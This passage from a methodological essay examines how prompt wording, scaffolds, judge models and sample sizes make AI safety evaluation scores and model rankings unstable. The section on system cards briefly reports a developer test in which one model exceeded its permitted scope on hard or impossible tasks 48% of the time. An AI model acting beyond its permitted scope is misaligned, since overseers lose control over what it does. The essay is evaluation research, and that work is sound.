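|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 points |

On the 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 leads Opus by 15 points with answer options and trails it by 15 without them. A rough calculation that ignores the pairing gives each lead a standard error of about 8 points, so either lead could be due to chance. The 30-point swing between formats has a standard error of about 11 points, so the format probably affected the gap, though this is the most striking of many possible comparisons.

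The main study casts doubt on how far this reversal generalizes. Opus already led GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points on the study's 500 multiple-choice sycophancy items, whereas GPT-5.2 led on the smaller set of questions in the same format. The two experiments also differed in method, since half of the answers in the smaller one came from a scaffold that asked the same question three times and merged the results.

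Changing the format also changed the scoring. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model graded the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore attributes the differences to the whole measurement procedure, not to a change in how safe the models are.

### What the generalizability coefficient shows

A generalizability coefficient, G, is the share of the variance in models' average scores that reflects stable differences between the models. For a study with four scaffolds and four benchmarks,

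G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/4 + V(model × benchmark)/4 + V(rest)/16],

where each V is a variance component. Variation that raises or lowers every model's score equally doesn't appear, because it can't change the ranking. A coefficient of 1 would mean that any similar set of tests would find the same differences between models. A coefficient of 0 would mean that the differences in average scores came entirely from the choice of tests.

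Gringras estimated G at 0.251. The variance he attributes to stable differences between models corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Together, these estimates imply that the choice of scaffolds and benchmarks adds an error with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points to each model's average.

G is also the correlation to expect between the models' average scores on two independent sets of tests. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two randomly chosen models keep the same order on both sets with probability

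1/2 + arcsin(G)/π.

For G = 0.251, this probability is 58%, little better than a coin toss. But the 95% interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the probability could be anywhere from 50% to 84%.

The interval is too wide to show whether an average safety score is nearly worthless or fairly good. This is mainly because the calculation used only five models, as Gemini was left out because of missing results. To get the interval, Gringras repeatedly drew five models from these five with replacement, so a typical draw contained only three or four different ones. The estimate also depends heavily on the data used. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, is 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini, and falls to 0.00 on the data before exclusions. Gringras concludes that a single average score shouldn't decide whether a developer releases a model, which is reasonable when the score's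 reliability is this uncertain.

The coefficient also depends on which models are compared. If the stable differences between them had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 2.6, the same error would give a G of 0.83. Leading models from early 2026 are hard to rank reliably because their scores are fairly close together.

A low G may reflect real differences between models rather than a fault in the tests. If one model is less biased than another but more sycophantic, a bias benchmark and a sycophancy benchmark should rank them differently. For the same reason, G is little help in predicting what would happen if an evaluator replaced one set of fraud requests with another. Gringras projects that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to 0.51, a level at which two models would keep their order about two-thirds of the time.

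### What happens when only the wording changes

Researchers first studied how prompt wording affects scores on tests of ability. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, by Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, summarizes two such studies from 2023. Sclar and colleagues found that small changes in formatting could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 points, and that formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. Mizrahi and colleagues found that rankings of models under different formats were only weakly or moderately correlated.

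In 2024 Maia Polo and colleagues gave 15 open models a general knowledge test in 100 formats. They recommended reporting the whole distribution of scores, including the low scores that people unfamiliar with prompting might get. The models in all three studies are now old, so the effects may differ in size for newer models.

In July 2026, a small team reported a five-day project that tested 14 models for dishonesty, attempts to persuade users, and sycophancy. They had another model write 26 variations of each prompt, from typing errors to changes of tone. The results were inconsistent across tests and models, except that hypothetical framing consistently increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models. On the sycophancy test, rephrasing a prompt changed most models' scores more than repeating it did.

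The project started from only two prompts for dishonesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy, with 20 repeats of each original and four of each variation. For dishonesty, each model gave eight answers per type of variation, compared with 40 to the original prompts. If a model fails half the time, the difference between its failure rates on the original and varied prompts has a standard error of about 19 percentage points. The project also covered 1,092 combinations of test, variation and model, of which about 55 would look significant by chance. With so little data, one would expect an inconsistent pattern whether or not wording matters, and the project can't show whether changing the prompts really changed which of any two models was safer.

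In a much larger study of wording, *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven open models to classify images, or images with accompanying text, as safe or unsafe. They worded the instruction in 15 ways without changing the task. For a given input, the probability that a model assigned to "unsafe" had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across wordings, depending on the model and benchmark.

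They also measured how well each model separated unsafe inputs from safe ones. The measure is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen unsafe input a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 0.5. These are the results on 2,037 images, where the reference wording was the same for every model:

| Model | Worst wording | Reference wording | Median wording | Best wording |
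|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.351 | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.805 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.467 | 0.762 | 0.781 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.430 | 0.747 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.493 | 0.736 | 0.766 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.486 | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.784 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.494 | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.515 | 0.595 | 0.652 | 0.712 |

The reference wording ranks the models almost as the median does, except that Qwen3-VL 4B moves from fifth to third. Gemma is still first and Llama last. But ranking the models by their worst wording almost exactly reverses the order, with Llama first and Gemma last. The ranking therefore depends on whether the evaluator cares about typical or worst-case performance. The worst wording may differ from model to model, though, so the worst-wording column doesn't describe a test that anyone would run.

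On the second benchmark, which combines images with text, Gemma's median fell to third, Qwen3-VL 8B came first, and Llama was last again. All these figures measure how well the models judge other people's content, and a model that judges badly may still refuse harmful requests reliably.

Text models that answered harmful requests also rank differently depending on the measure. The five models in the earlier table of union rates are in the same order on the original wording as on the average of five wordings, but Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from third place to last when they are ranked by union rate.

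### What system cards can support

Developers' own comparisons range from very large differences to claims that two models are about equal. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Few prompts are enough to detect a gap this large. If each model were tested on 25 separate tasks, 12 failures against none would give a p-value of about 0.0001, although Astra's true failure rate could still be as high as 11%. OpenAI designed the test in response to a specific incident, so the gap may be smaller on other kinds of task.

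OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work covered more than 54,000 tasks, and Futurum Group reports that Astra raised about half as many serious warning flags as Sol. If the tasks were independent, 30 flags for Sol and 15 for Astra would be just enough for a statistically significant difference, a gap of 0.03 percentage points. If about 5% of tasks raised a flag, the smallest significant gap would be about 0.26 points. Coding tasks from one company often involve the same projects, so the smallest detectable gaps are probably larger. Even so, a test with 54,000 tasks can detect much smaller differences than most safety tests can.

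When Anthropic compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 5 without a system prompt, the margins of error were ± 0.73 points for Fable and ± 0.16 for Opus. If these are ordinary 95% margins, they correspond to about 3,600 independent answers from Fable and 53,000 from Opus. Opus's reported lead of 1.67 points would then be statistically significant, since the threshold at these sample sizes is about 0.75 points.

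However, the requests were in seven languages. If they were translations of one another, all translations of a request got the same result, and the margins of error were calculated without accounting for this, a gap would have to be almost 2 points to be significant, and the reported gap is smaller.

Showing that two models are equally safe can take more prompts than showing that they differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as performing "comparably to Claude Opus 4.8" in evaluations that include harmful requests. An evaluator can support such a claim by setting a limit on how large a difference would be too small to matter, then checking that the 90% interval for the measured difference stays within that limit in either direction. Gringras used a limit of 2 points when comparing scaffolds. For two models that each answer safely 95% of the time, a limit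 of 1 point would require about 2,600 independent prompts per model, even if the measured rates were equal. Giving both models the same prompts would reduce that number.

### Which differences survive

Very large differences in safety scores usually remain when the prompts change. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) presents a benchmark that automatically writes new prompts as governments regulate new risks. On a safety scale from 0 to 1, Mistral Large scored 0.17 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89. Prompts in languages other than English lowered some models' scores, by up to 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A drop of that size would still leave Claude Haiku 4.5 far ahead of Mistral Large, but it could easily reverse the order of DeepSeek R1 (0.48) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.52). The gap between the two DeepSeek models is therefore weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that reasoning doesn't make a model safer.

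Models in the middle of a ranking tend to change places more than those at the top or bottom. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models under several benchmarks and scoring methods. The models at the extremes mostly kept their places, while one in the middle moved across nine positions. Zhang found the same pattern among six models when only the judge's instructions changed. A model in the middle often has close neighbors on both sides, so a small change in its score can move it several places. These moves therefore don't mean that it behaves more erratically than other models. Buyers often have to choose between models whose scores are this close.

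Even a large difference between models can depend on how they are used. Map-reduce scaffolding nearly erased the 38-point gap between Opus and Llama on sycophancy, although the original questions stayed the same. A model that would keep its lead on any number of new prompts sent to it directly may therefore lose that lead in a new scaffold.

The studies so far don't show how often similarly safe models swap ranks when only the test prompts change and the type of harm, the judge and the system prompt stay the same. To find out, several teams could independently write prompts from the same description of, say, fraud. About 20 models with similar safety would then answer every prompt more than once. For each pair of models, the researchers would use one set of prompts to calculate the chance that another set would reverse their order, as in the example of A and B, and then count how often the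 other sets did.

Evaluators should count how often the order of the models reverses, both between halves of one team's prompt set and between different teams' sets. If both counts matched the rate expected from treating prompts as a random sample, that method would account for the choice of author as well as the choice of prompts. If the order reversed more often between teams than between halves of one set, an error bar based on a single team's prompts would be too narrow. Adding a set of requests from real users would test whether invented prompts give the same order as actual use.

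The study would need about 140 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a reversal rate of 30% from an expected 20%. Twenty models form 190 pairs, but pairs that share a model aren't independent, so the study would probably have to cover several types of harm.

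## Whether the variation comes from the prompts or from the scoring

When rewording a prompt changes the score, the model may have behaved differently, or the scoring method may have treated the same behavior differently. When Gringras switched from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, a judge model also replaced the program that had extracted the answers, so either explanation is possible. An evaluator needs to know which is right to decide whether to correct the scoring or add prompts to a small, unrepresentative set, because neither fix solves the other problem.

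### Right answers that a rigid rule marks wrong

Many studies that found large effects of wording scored the answers with simple rules. For a multiple-choice question, a rule may count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that such rules produced much of the apparent sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of the instructions for each benchmark. They scored the responses with the usual rules, where these existed, and with a judge model that saw the question, the correct answer and the response.

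On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the rule, depending on the wording. The standard deviation across wordings was 28 points with the rule and half a point with the judge. The judge also made the ranking of four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between the rankings under two wordings from 0.30 to 0.92.

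The judge didn't remove the problem on GPQA Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, where the same correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On a mathematics benchmark, a rule that recognized equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's (0.96 for both), so a well-designed rule can work too.

Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. On 73% of the questions, the model was right on all 12 wordings or wrong on all 12. They take this as evidence that wording matters little, but wording changed whether the answer was correct on the other 27%. The gains and losses mostly canceled out in the average, much as Zhou and colleagues found when they reworded harmful requests.

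*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) describes the same problem on a general knowledge test. One of five wordings left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many responses. Messing excluded that wording. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of error related to wording to 70%.

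In these tests the judge only had to check answers against a key. A judge of harmful requests must decide what counts as harm without a key, so replacing a rigid rule with a judge may add variation instead of removing it.

### Five prompt sets crossed with five scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Emaan Bilal Khan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT used a crossed (factorial) design. They took five safety benchmarks based on AI companies' usage policies and scored the answers to each one's prompts with all five scorers. A scorer here is a judge model together with its instructions, scale and threshold.

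The 13 tested models were all open: four standard chat models, three that developers had altered to stop them refusing, and six other fine-tuned versions. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that one answer, so the models' own randomness can't explain the differences between scorers. These are the results for the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Unsafe rate |
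|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Almost anything that answers the question | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Specific and convincing help | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | At least 4 on a five-point scale of policy violation | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

Across the whole study, a model's unsafe rate varied more across scorers (median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points) than across prompt sets (9.9 points). But the scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models (p = 0.05, one-sided), and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive" because the sample is small. Some of the 13 are also modified versions of others, so they provide less evidence than 13 unrelated models would.

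These standard deviations measure variation in the unsafe rate, not in the order of the models, so the researchers also ranked the models under each combination of prompts and scorer. They left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it flagged nearly everything. The ranking was stable at the top and bottom, but the ranks of the seven least stable models had standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places. The three that moved most were all fine-tuned for finance or medicine.

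The prompts also affected how much the scorers disagreed. HarmEval used a toxicity filter to select its prompts, and swapping scorers changed the results on those prompts by an average of 19.7 points. StrongREJECT used prompts with specific, checkable answers, and swapping scorers changed its results by an average of 10.7 points. Evaluators can therefore reduce disagreement between scorers by choosing clearer prompts, although borderline requests may be the ones they most want to test.

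Agreement between the benchmarks also depended on the kind of harm. They ranked the models similarly on fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but much less so on privacy (0.29). The privacy prompts included questions about how data breaches expose personal information. Some scorers flagged any substantial explanation, while others flagged only answers with steps a reader could follow.

### Messing's variance model

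The MIT study treats each scorer as a single unit. Messing separated the judge model from the wording of its instructions, using AILuminate, the benchmark MLCommons uses to grade chatbots. MLCommons funded Messing's study.

Messing took 36 requests, three from each hazard category, and collected one answer to each from four models: GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. After exclusions, 141 items remained, each a request paired with one model's answer. Three judge models each graded every item eight times under every combination of five grading-prompt wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 gradings cost about $12.

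The five wordings were versions of the judge's instructions. Each request to the tested models had only one wording, and each model answered it once, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether rewording a request changes how a model behaves.

At a given temperature, the model divides each verdict into

verdict = overall mean + item + wording + judge + item-by-wording + item-by-judge + wording-by-judge + remaining noise.

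The judge part captures how strict a judge is overall. The item-by-judge part captures disagreement about particular answers, such as a refusal that one judge accepts and another considers inadequate. After estimating the variance V of each part, an evaluator can project the error of a new design with n items, w wordings, j judges and r repeated gradings:

variance of the average = V(item)/n + V(wording)/w + V(judge)/j + V(item × wording)/(nw) + V(item × judge)/(nj) + V(wording × judge)/(wj) + V(noise)/(nwjr).

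More items don't reduce the terms for wording, judge or wording-by-judge, because the same strict judge grades every added item. An invented example with 150 items, one judge and one wording shows how much this matters:

| Source | Variance | Share of the variance of a single verdict | Share of the error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.0100 | 22% | 7% |
| Wording | 0.0001 | 0.2% | 10% |
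| Judge | 0.0004 | 0.9% | 40% |
| Item × wording | 0.0020 | 4% | 1% |
| Item × judge | 0.0200 | 44% | 13% |
| Wording × judge | 0.0002 | 0.4% | 20% |
| Remaining noise | 0.0130 | 28% | 9% |

The judge's overall strictness accounts for little of the variation in single verdicts, but it contributes the most error to the average. The standard error of the average is 3.2 points. Using nine times as many items would reduce it only to 2.7 points, while using three judges and three wordings on the original 150 items, which takes the same number of gradings, would reduce it to 1.8.

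Messing's results show the same pattern. In the April 2026 version of the paper, item-by-judge disagreement accounts for 43.9% of the variance in single verdicts. A later version instead breaks down the error in the average score, attributing 43.8% to judges, 16.7% to item-by-judge disagreement and 12.4% to wording-by-judge disagreement. With 141 items, these later shares imply that the judge component of a single verdict is only about a fiftieth as large as the item-by-judge component.

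Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Tripling only the judges or only the wordings could cut it by at most 42%, because that divides the variance by at most three. The remaining gain comes from averaging over combinations of judge and wording. Using five wordings and repeating every grading eight times would reduce the standard error by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost.

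These projections rest on only three judges, too few to estimate precisely how much judges in general differ in strictness. If strictness is normally distributed, a 95% interval for its standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. The shares of variance also depend on the scale. Switching to the logit scale used in logistic regression raises item-by-judge disagreement from 44% to 87% of the variance in single verdicts.

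Better judges may not solve the problem. Messing had nine judges grade 24 of the items. Item-by-judge disagreement was largest among the three most advanced proprietary models, where it accounted for 60.6% of the variance, compared with 23.8% among the original three judges on the same items. However, about 94% of verdicts in the main study were "safe," so the 24 items probably include only a few borderline answers, and one or two of them could produce this difference.

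### Why wording looked harmless in one study and decisive in another

In the April 2026 version of the paper, Messing concludes that rewording the judge's instructions contributes little to the variation in results and that evaluators should add judges or items instead. But Zhang found that same month that rewording the judge's instructions changed DeepSeek V3's unsafe rate from 13.3% to 37.5%.

Zhang's and Messing's results conflict partly because they report the effect of wording differently. DeepSeek V3's rates under Zhang's 12 wordings have a standard deviation of about 9 points, which is a variance of about 0.008. Its average rate is 26%, so a single verdict has a variance of 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19. Wording therefore accounts for about 4% of the variance, which is also about Messing's figure. A share of variance that looks negligible can correspond to a 24-point range in rates.

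Some of the difference is real, because most of Messing's 4% comes from wording that changed verdicts on particular items without changing the overall rate. The unsafe rate in that study was 6%, and the published shares imply that the standard deviation of the overall rate across wordings was at most about 2.6 percentage points.

The mixture of requests probably explains much of the remaining gap. A quarter of Zhang's 400 requests concern copyright, and the six models' average unsafe rate on those varied by 39.6 percentage points between wordings. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Across all requests, the average rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6% depending on the wording, and copyright could account for about 10 points of that 12-point difference. In Messing's sample, no category makes up more than about a twelfth of the items.

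Disagreement is also less likely when a model gives few borderline answers. GPT-4.1's unsafe rate varied only from 3.2% to 5.2% in Zhang's experiment, which is closer to what Messing found.

The two studies also varied the wording in different ways. Messing had a language model paraphrase one instruction, and warns that these paraphrases may be more alike than instructions people write independently, so the estimated effect of wording is a lower bound. Zhang varied the judge's assigned role and whether it examined the response claim by claim. But DeepSeek V3's rate still varied by up to 20.1 points among wordings with the same role and method, so these deliberate changes can't be the main explanation.

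Zhang's main experiment also used a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With one judge, the experiment can't separate a wording's general effect from its effect on how that particular judge scores. Messing's model puts these judge-specific effects in the wording-by-judge component, which accounts for 12.4% of the error in the average. An evaluator who looked only at the wording component would miss that error.

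### Why a strict judge can change the comparison

If the same judge grades two models and its strictness raises both unsafe rates by the same amount, the difference between the rates doesn't change. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) relies on this to compare models without correct labels. In its experiments, the choice of tested model accounted for more variance than the choice of judge or auditor, a second model used in the testing. This held even among models with similar safety training, although the judge and auditor still had substantial effects.

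The cancellation can fail, as it did in Zhang's data. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 both had an unsafe rate of 3.9% under one wording of the judge's instructions. Under another wording, the rates for the same answers were 5.2% and 17.7%, respectively. A stricter reading adds more failures to a model with more borderline answers. The order of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 was even less stable. It changed with the wording in 84% of the samples that Zhang redrew from the 400 requests.

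Changing the judge model can have the same effect. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five judges score the quality of three models' conversations from 1 to 10. GPT-5.2 beat Llama 3.3 by 0.10 points when Llama was the judge and by 1.77 when GPT-5.2 was the judge. Qwen 2.5, the weakest model according to the other judges, ranked itself first. The scores measure general quality, so the gaps may differ in a safety test.

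With one judge and 80 scenarios, judge bias contributed more than 94% of the variance in a model's average score, and adding scenarios would not have reduced that contribution. Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges so that each grades an equal share of the answers. This balances the judges' overall strictness and requires the same number of gradings as using a single judge. When comparing two models, it makes sense to have the same judge grade both models' answers to a given prompt.

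For ranking two models, the variance that matters most is therefore the model-by-judge interaction, which is how much the gap between their scores depends on the judge. Messing's analysis doesn't estimate this interaction, which the paper lists as a limitation. The 49% projection applies to an average score, so the gain for the difference between two models could be larger or smaller.

### What a crossed design must contain

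Zhang's supplementary experiment gave a misleading comparison of judge models because it changed the judge and the grading instructions together. Of the three judges, only GLM-5 used the third version of each set of instructions, and it used no other version. GLM-5 appeared to be the strictest, flagging 14.2% of answers on average, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet had graded with all the wordings in the main experiment, and it flagged about 17% of answers with the ones GLM-5 used, which made Sonnet the stricter judge when the instructions matched.

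To separate the sources, an evaluator needs data for each of these comparisons:

| What stays the same | What changes | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, judge and instructions | The judge grades again | Noise in the judge |
| Answer and judge | Wording of the judge's instructions | Sensitivity to the instructions |
| Answer and instructions | Judge model | Disagreement between judges |
| Request and wording | The tested model answers again | Noise in the tested model |
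| Request | Wording of the request | Sensitivity of the tested model |
| Type of request | Request | Differences between requests |

The last three comparisons need the same judge and instructions throughout. Each wording of a request also needs several answers. Otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether the new wording changed the model's behavior or the model just happened to answer differently the second time.

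*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that 44.7% of the variance in one set of judge scores came from differences between repeated gradings for the same question. If each judge had graded each question only once, this noise would have looked like disagreement between judges.

The evaluator must run at least two models through the whole design to estimate how much the gap between them changes with the judge, the instructions, the request and its wording. She doesn't have to repeat every combination equally often. She can repeat the grading on a smaller set of answers, as long as it includes enough borderline cases.

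None of these experiments includes all six comparisons. Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed whole prompt sets and collected only one answer to each prompt. Messing and Zhang never reworded the requests. Hua and colleagues reworded their prompts, but those were questions with known answers. So there is good evidence that scoring causes more variation than prompts for some choices of scorer and prompt set, but only weak evidence that it causes more than rewording a single harmful request does.

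### Agreement among judges and accuracy

A crossed design measures how much judges disagree, but judges can agree and still be wrong. Suppose three judges each label 90% of answers correctly. If their errors are independent, they are unanimous on 73% of answers, and the majority is right 97% of the time. If they all make the same errors, they are unanimous on every answer, but the majority is right only 90% of the time.

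Language models may well share errors, since they learn from similar text. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apology at the start of a response shifted a judge's preferences by up to 98%. If every judge on a panel had this weakness, averaging their verdicts would not remove it. Zhu and colleagues' method would not remove it either, because they define a judge's bias as its distance from the panel's average.

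Consistent scores across prompt sets do not show that a scorer is accurate. JailbreakBench's scorer was the most stable in the MIT study, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points across prompt sets. A scorer that labeled every answer unsafe would have a standard deviation of zero, even though it would mislabel every safe answer.

In a separate test, Messing compared judges with nine people who decided which of two countries each of 50 responses favored. A single combination of judge, wording and temperature matched the human majority 76% of the time on average, and the recommended averaging raised this to 80%. More than a quarter of the single combinations still did better than averaging, but an evaluator couldn't have identified them without the human labels. The nine people agreed only moderately. If people disagree about what counts as harm, as they might about privacy, the evaluator has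 to choose a definition before she can call any judge accurate.

Zhang suggests having people label the answers on which the judge's verdict changed. That could show which instructions work best, but it would miss errors that every version of the instructions produces, because those verdicts are unanimous. People should therefore also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. If they checked 200 and found no errors, the error rate among unanimous verdicts could still be as high as about 1.5%, which is large compared with a reported unsafe rate of 3%.

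## How many prompts and repeats a comparison needs

Generating and grading each answer costs money, and the five views lead to different ways of spending it. An evaluator who limits her claim to a fixed test set needs no additional prompts and can spend the whole budget on repeats. Simonsohn, who wants to explain differences between stimuli, would settle for five to ten well-chosen ones. Generalizing to untested prompts takes many more, and psychologists have worked out what happens when researchers try to compensate for having too few stimuli.

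### Why more participants stop helping

The power of a study is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. If participants are the only random factor, adding enough of them brings power close to 100%. Judd and colleagues explain in their 2017 review that when the stimuli are also a sample and their number is fixed, power levels off below 100%, however many people take part.

Suppose each condition has its own stimuli, every participant responds to all of them, and differences between stimuli account for 30% of the variance in responses. Their formula then gives a study with eight stimuli at most about a 20% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation), and a study with 32 stimuli at most about a 70% chance. In one research area they mention, the average study had 80 participants and only 12 stimuli.

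They advise enlarging whichever sample varies more or, if the two vary about equally, whichever is smaller. Adding ten stimuli to a study that has ten helps far more than adding ten participants to a study that has 300. A researcher can also raise power by making the stimuli more alike, for example by editing facial hair out of photographs, but the result then applies only to faces edited that way.

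The ceiling also limits replications. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends using more stimuli, and new ones, either in place of the original set or in addition to it. It cites the "risky shift," the finding that groups make riskier choices than individuals, as a cautionary example. Almost all studies of the risky shift used the same set of stimuli, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

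In the worked example, model B was 3 points safer than model A on 50 prompts with 20 repeats. If the evaluator runs the same 50 prompts again, only the repeat noise changes, and A has about a 2% chance of coming out ahead. With 50 new prompts from the same source, the chance is 20%. Rerunning the old prompts is a weak test of the claim that B is safer in general, because B would probably come out ahead again even if the claim were false.

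### Dividing a budget between prompts and repeats

The squared standard error of the gap between two models, derived earlier, is s_d²/J + s_w²/(JK) for J prompts and K repeats. In the worked example s_d², the variance of the true gap from prompt to prompt, is 0.0274, and s_w², the repeat noise, is 0.10. The standard error with 50 prompts and 20 repeats was 2.55 points. Doubling the repeats to 40 gives

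√(0.0274/50 + 0.10/2,000) = 0.0245, or 2.45 points.

Twice the number of answers has bought a tenth of a point. Even with unlimited repeats the first term remains, so the standard error can't fall below √(0.0274/50), or 2.34 points. If the evaluator instead spends the original 1,000 answers per model on 200 prompts with five repeats each, she gets

√(0.0274/200 + 0.10/1,000) = 0.0154, or 1.54 points.

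The total number of answers is the same, so the whole improvement comes from the first term. With 1,000 prompts and one repeat, the standard error would be 1.13 points.

*How Low Can You Go* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives a shorthand for this. If r is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt, k answers to that prompt count as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. For the difference between A and B, r is 0.0274/(0.0274 + 0.10), or 0.215. Twenty repeats therefore count as about 3.9 independent comparisons, and adding more repeats cannot raise that number above 1/r, or 4.7.

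How many prompts would the evaluator need to detect a true gap of 3 points with 80% power? A result is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and a normally distributed estimate falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 80% of the time. The true gap therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for the number of prompts gives

J = (2.80 / 0.03)² × (0.0274 + 0.10/K).

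The last column of the table is based on assumed costs of $2 to write and check a new prompt and 10 cents to get and grade one answer from each model.

| Repeats per prompt | Prompts needed | Answers per model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,110 | 1,110 | $2,330 |
| 5 | 413 | 2,065 | $1,030 |
| 20 | 282 | 5,640 | $1,130 |
| Unlimited | 239 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The original 50 prompts with 20 repeats gave only about a 22% chance of detecting a 3-point gap. More repeats of the same prompts could have raised that to 25% at most, the same kind of limit psychologists face when they add participants but not stimuli.

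One repeat per prompt needs the fewest answers, but it is the cheapest plan only if prompts cost next to nothing, as they might for a developer who replays stored conversations. Otherwise, the cheapest number of repeats is roughly

K = √((s_w² / s_d²) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a repeat)).

With the prices above, this is √(3.65 × 20), or between eight and nine repeats, at a total cost of about $970. The evaluator has to estimate the two variances from a pilot that runs each prompt at least twice. A short test chosen using item response theory needs fewer prompts, but it is designed to reproduce the score on a known benchmark.

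Other fitted models also show more benefit from adding something other than repeats. Messing's plan for a general knowledge test adds new questions first and uses rewordings only when the questions run out. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one repeat to 20 raised the generalizability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

An evaluator should keep all the answers to a prompt together in the analysis, however she divides the budget between prompts and repeats. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares models on 200 prompts with eight answers each. It notes that a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the data, has to redraw whole prompts with every model's answers attached. Otherwise the calculation loses the benefit of giving the models the same prompts.

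### When repeats are worth their cost

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that the noise from repeated answers to a question was usually larger than the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest gap a paired comparison can detect with one answer per question is about 8 points. Averaging many answers to each question reduces that to between 2 and 4 points.

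This is compatible with the budget calculation. In the worked example, repeat noise is also the larger of the two variances, and the first few repeats help a lot. On 50 prompts, going from one repeat to five cuts the standard error from 5.05 to 3.08 points, while 15 more repeats only cut it to 2.55. Repeats are worth adding when the evaluator can't get more prompts, as with a published benchmark. However, the paper's data all come from tests with right answers. Refusals may vary less from one repeat to the next, in which case repeats would help less.

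The best evidence on how often a model's response to the same request varies comes from *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026). Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each across four temperatures. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label.

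For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen took the most common of the 20 labels as the reference and checked how often smaller samples agreed with it. A single answer agreed 92.5% of the time, the majority of three answers 95.1%, and the majority of ten 97.8%. These figures are somewhat high because the small samples come from the same 20 answers that set the reference. Temperature made a large difference. When Larsen used only the five answers at a given temperature, a single answer agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

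One answer per prompt can be enough to estimate a model's average unsafe rate, even if many labels are wrong, because some errors make the model look safer and others less safe. If single answers disagree with the usual label 7.5% of the time, variation between repeated answers adds a standard error of at most about 0.9 percentage points to an unsafe rate measured on 876 prompts. Larsen's conclusion that a reliable safety evaluation needs more than one answer per prompt does hold for verdicts on particular requests.

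The instability was also concentrated in borderline requests. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. This was true of 89% of the copyright requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. An evaluator could therefore run every prompt two or three times and save further repeats for the ones with mixed results. She would still need to weight each prompt equally in the average, or the borderline requests would dominate it.

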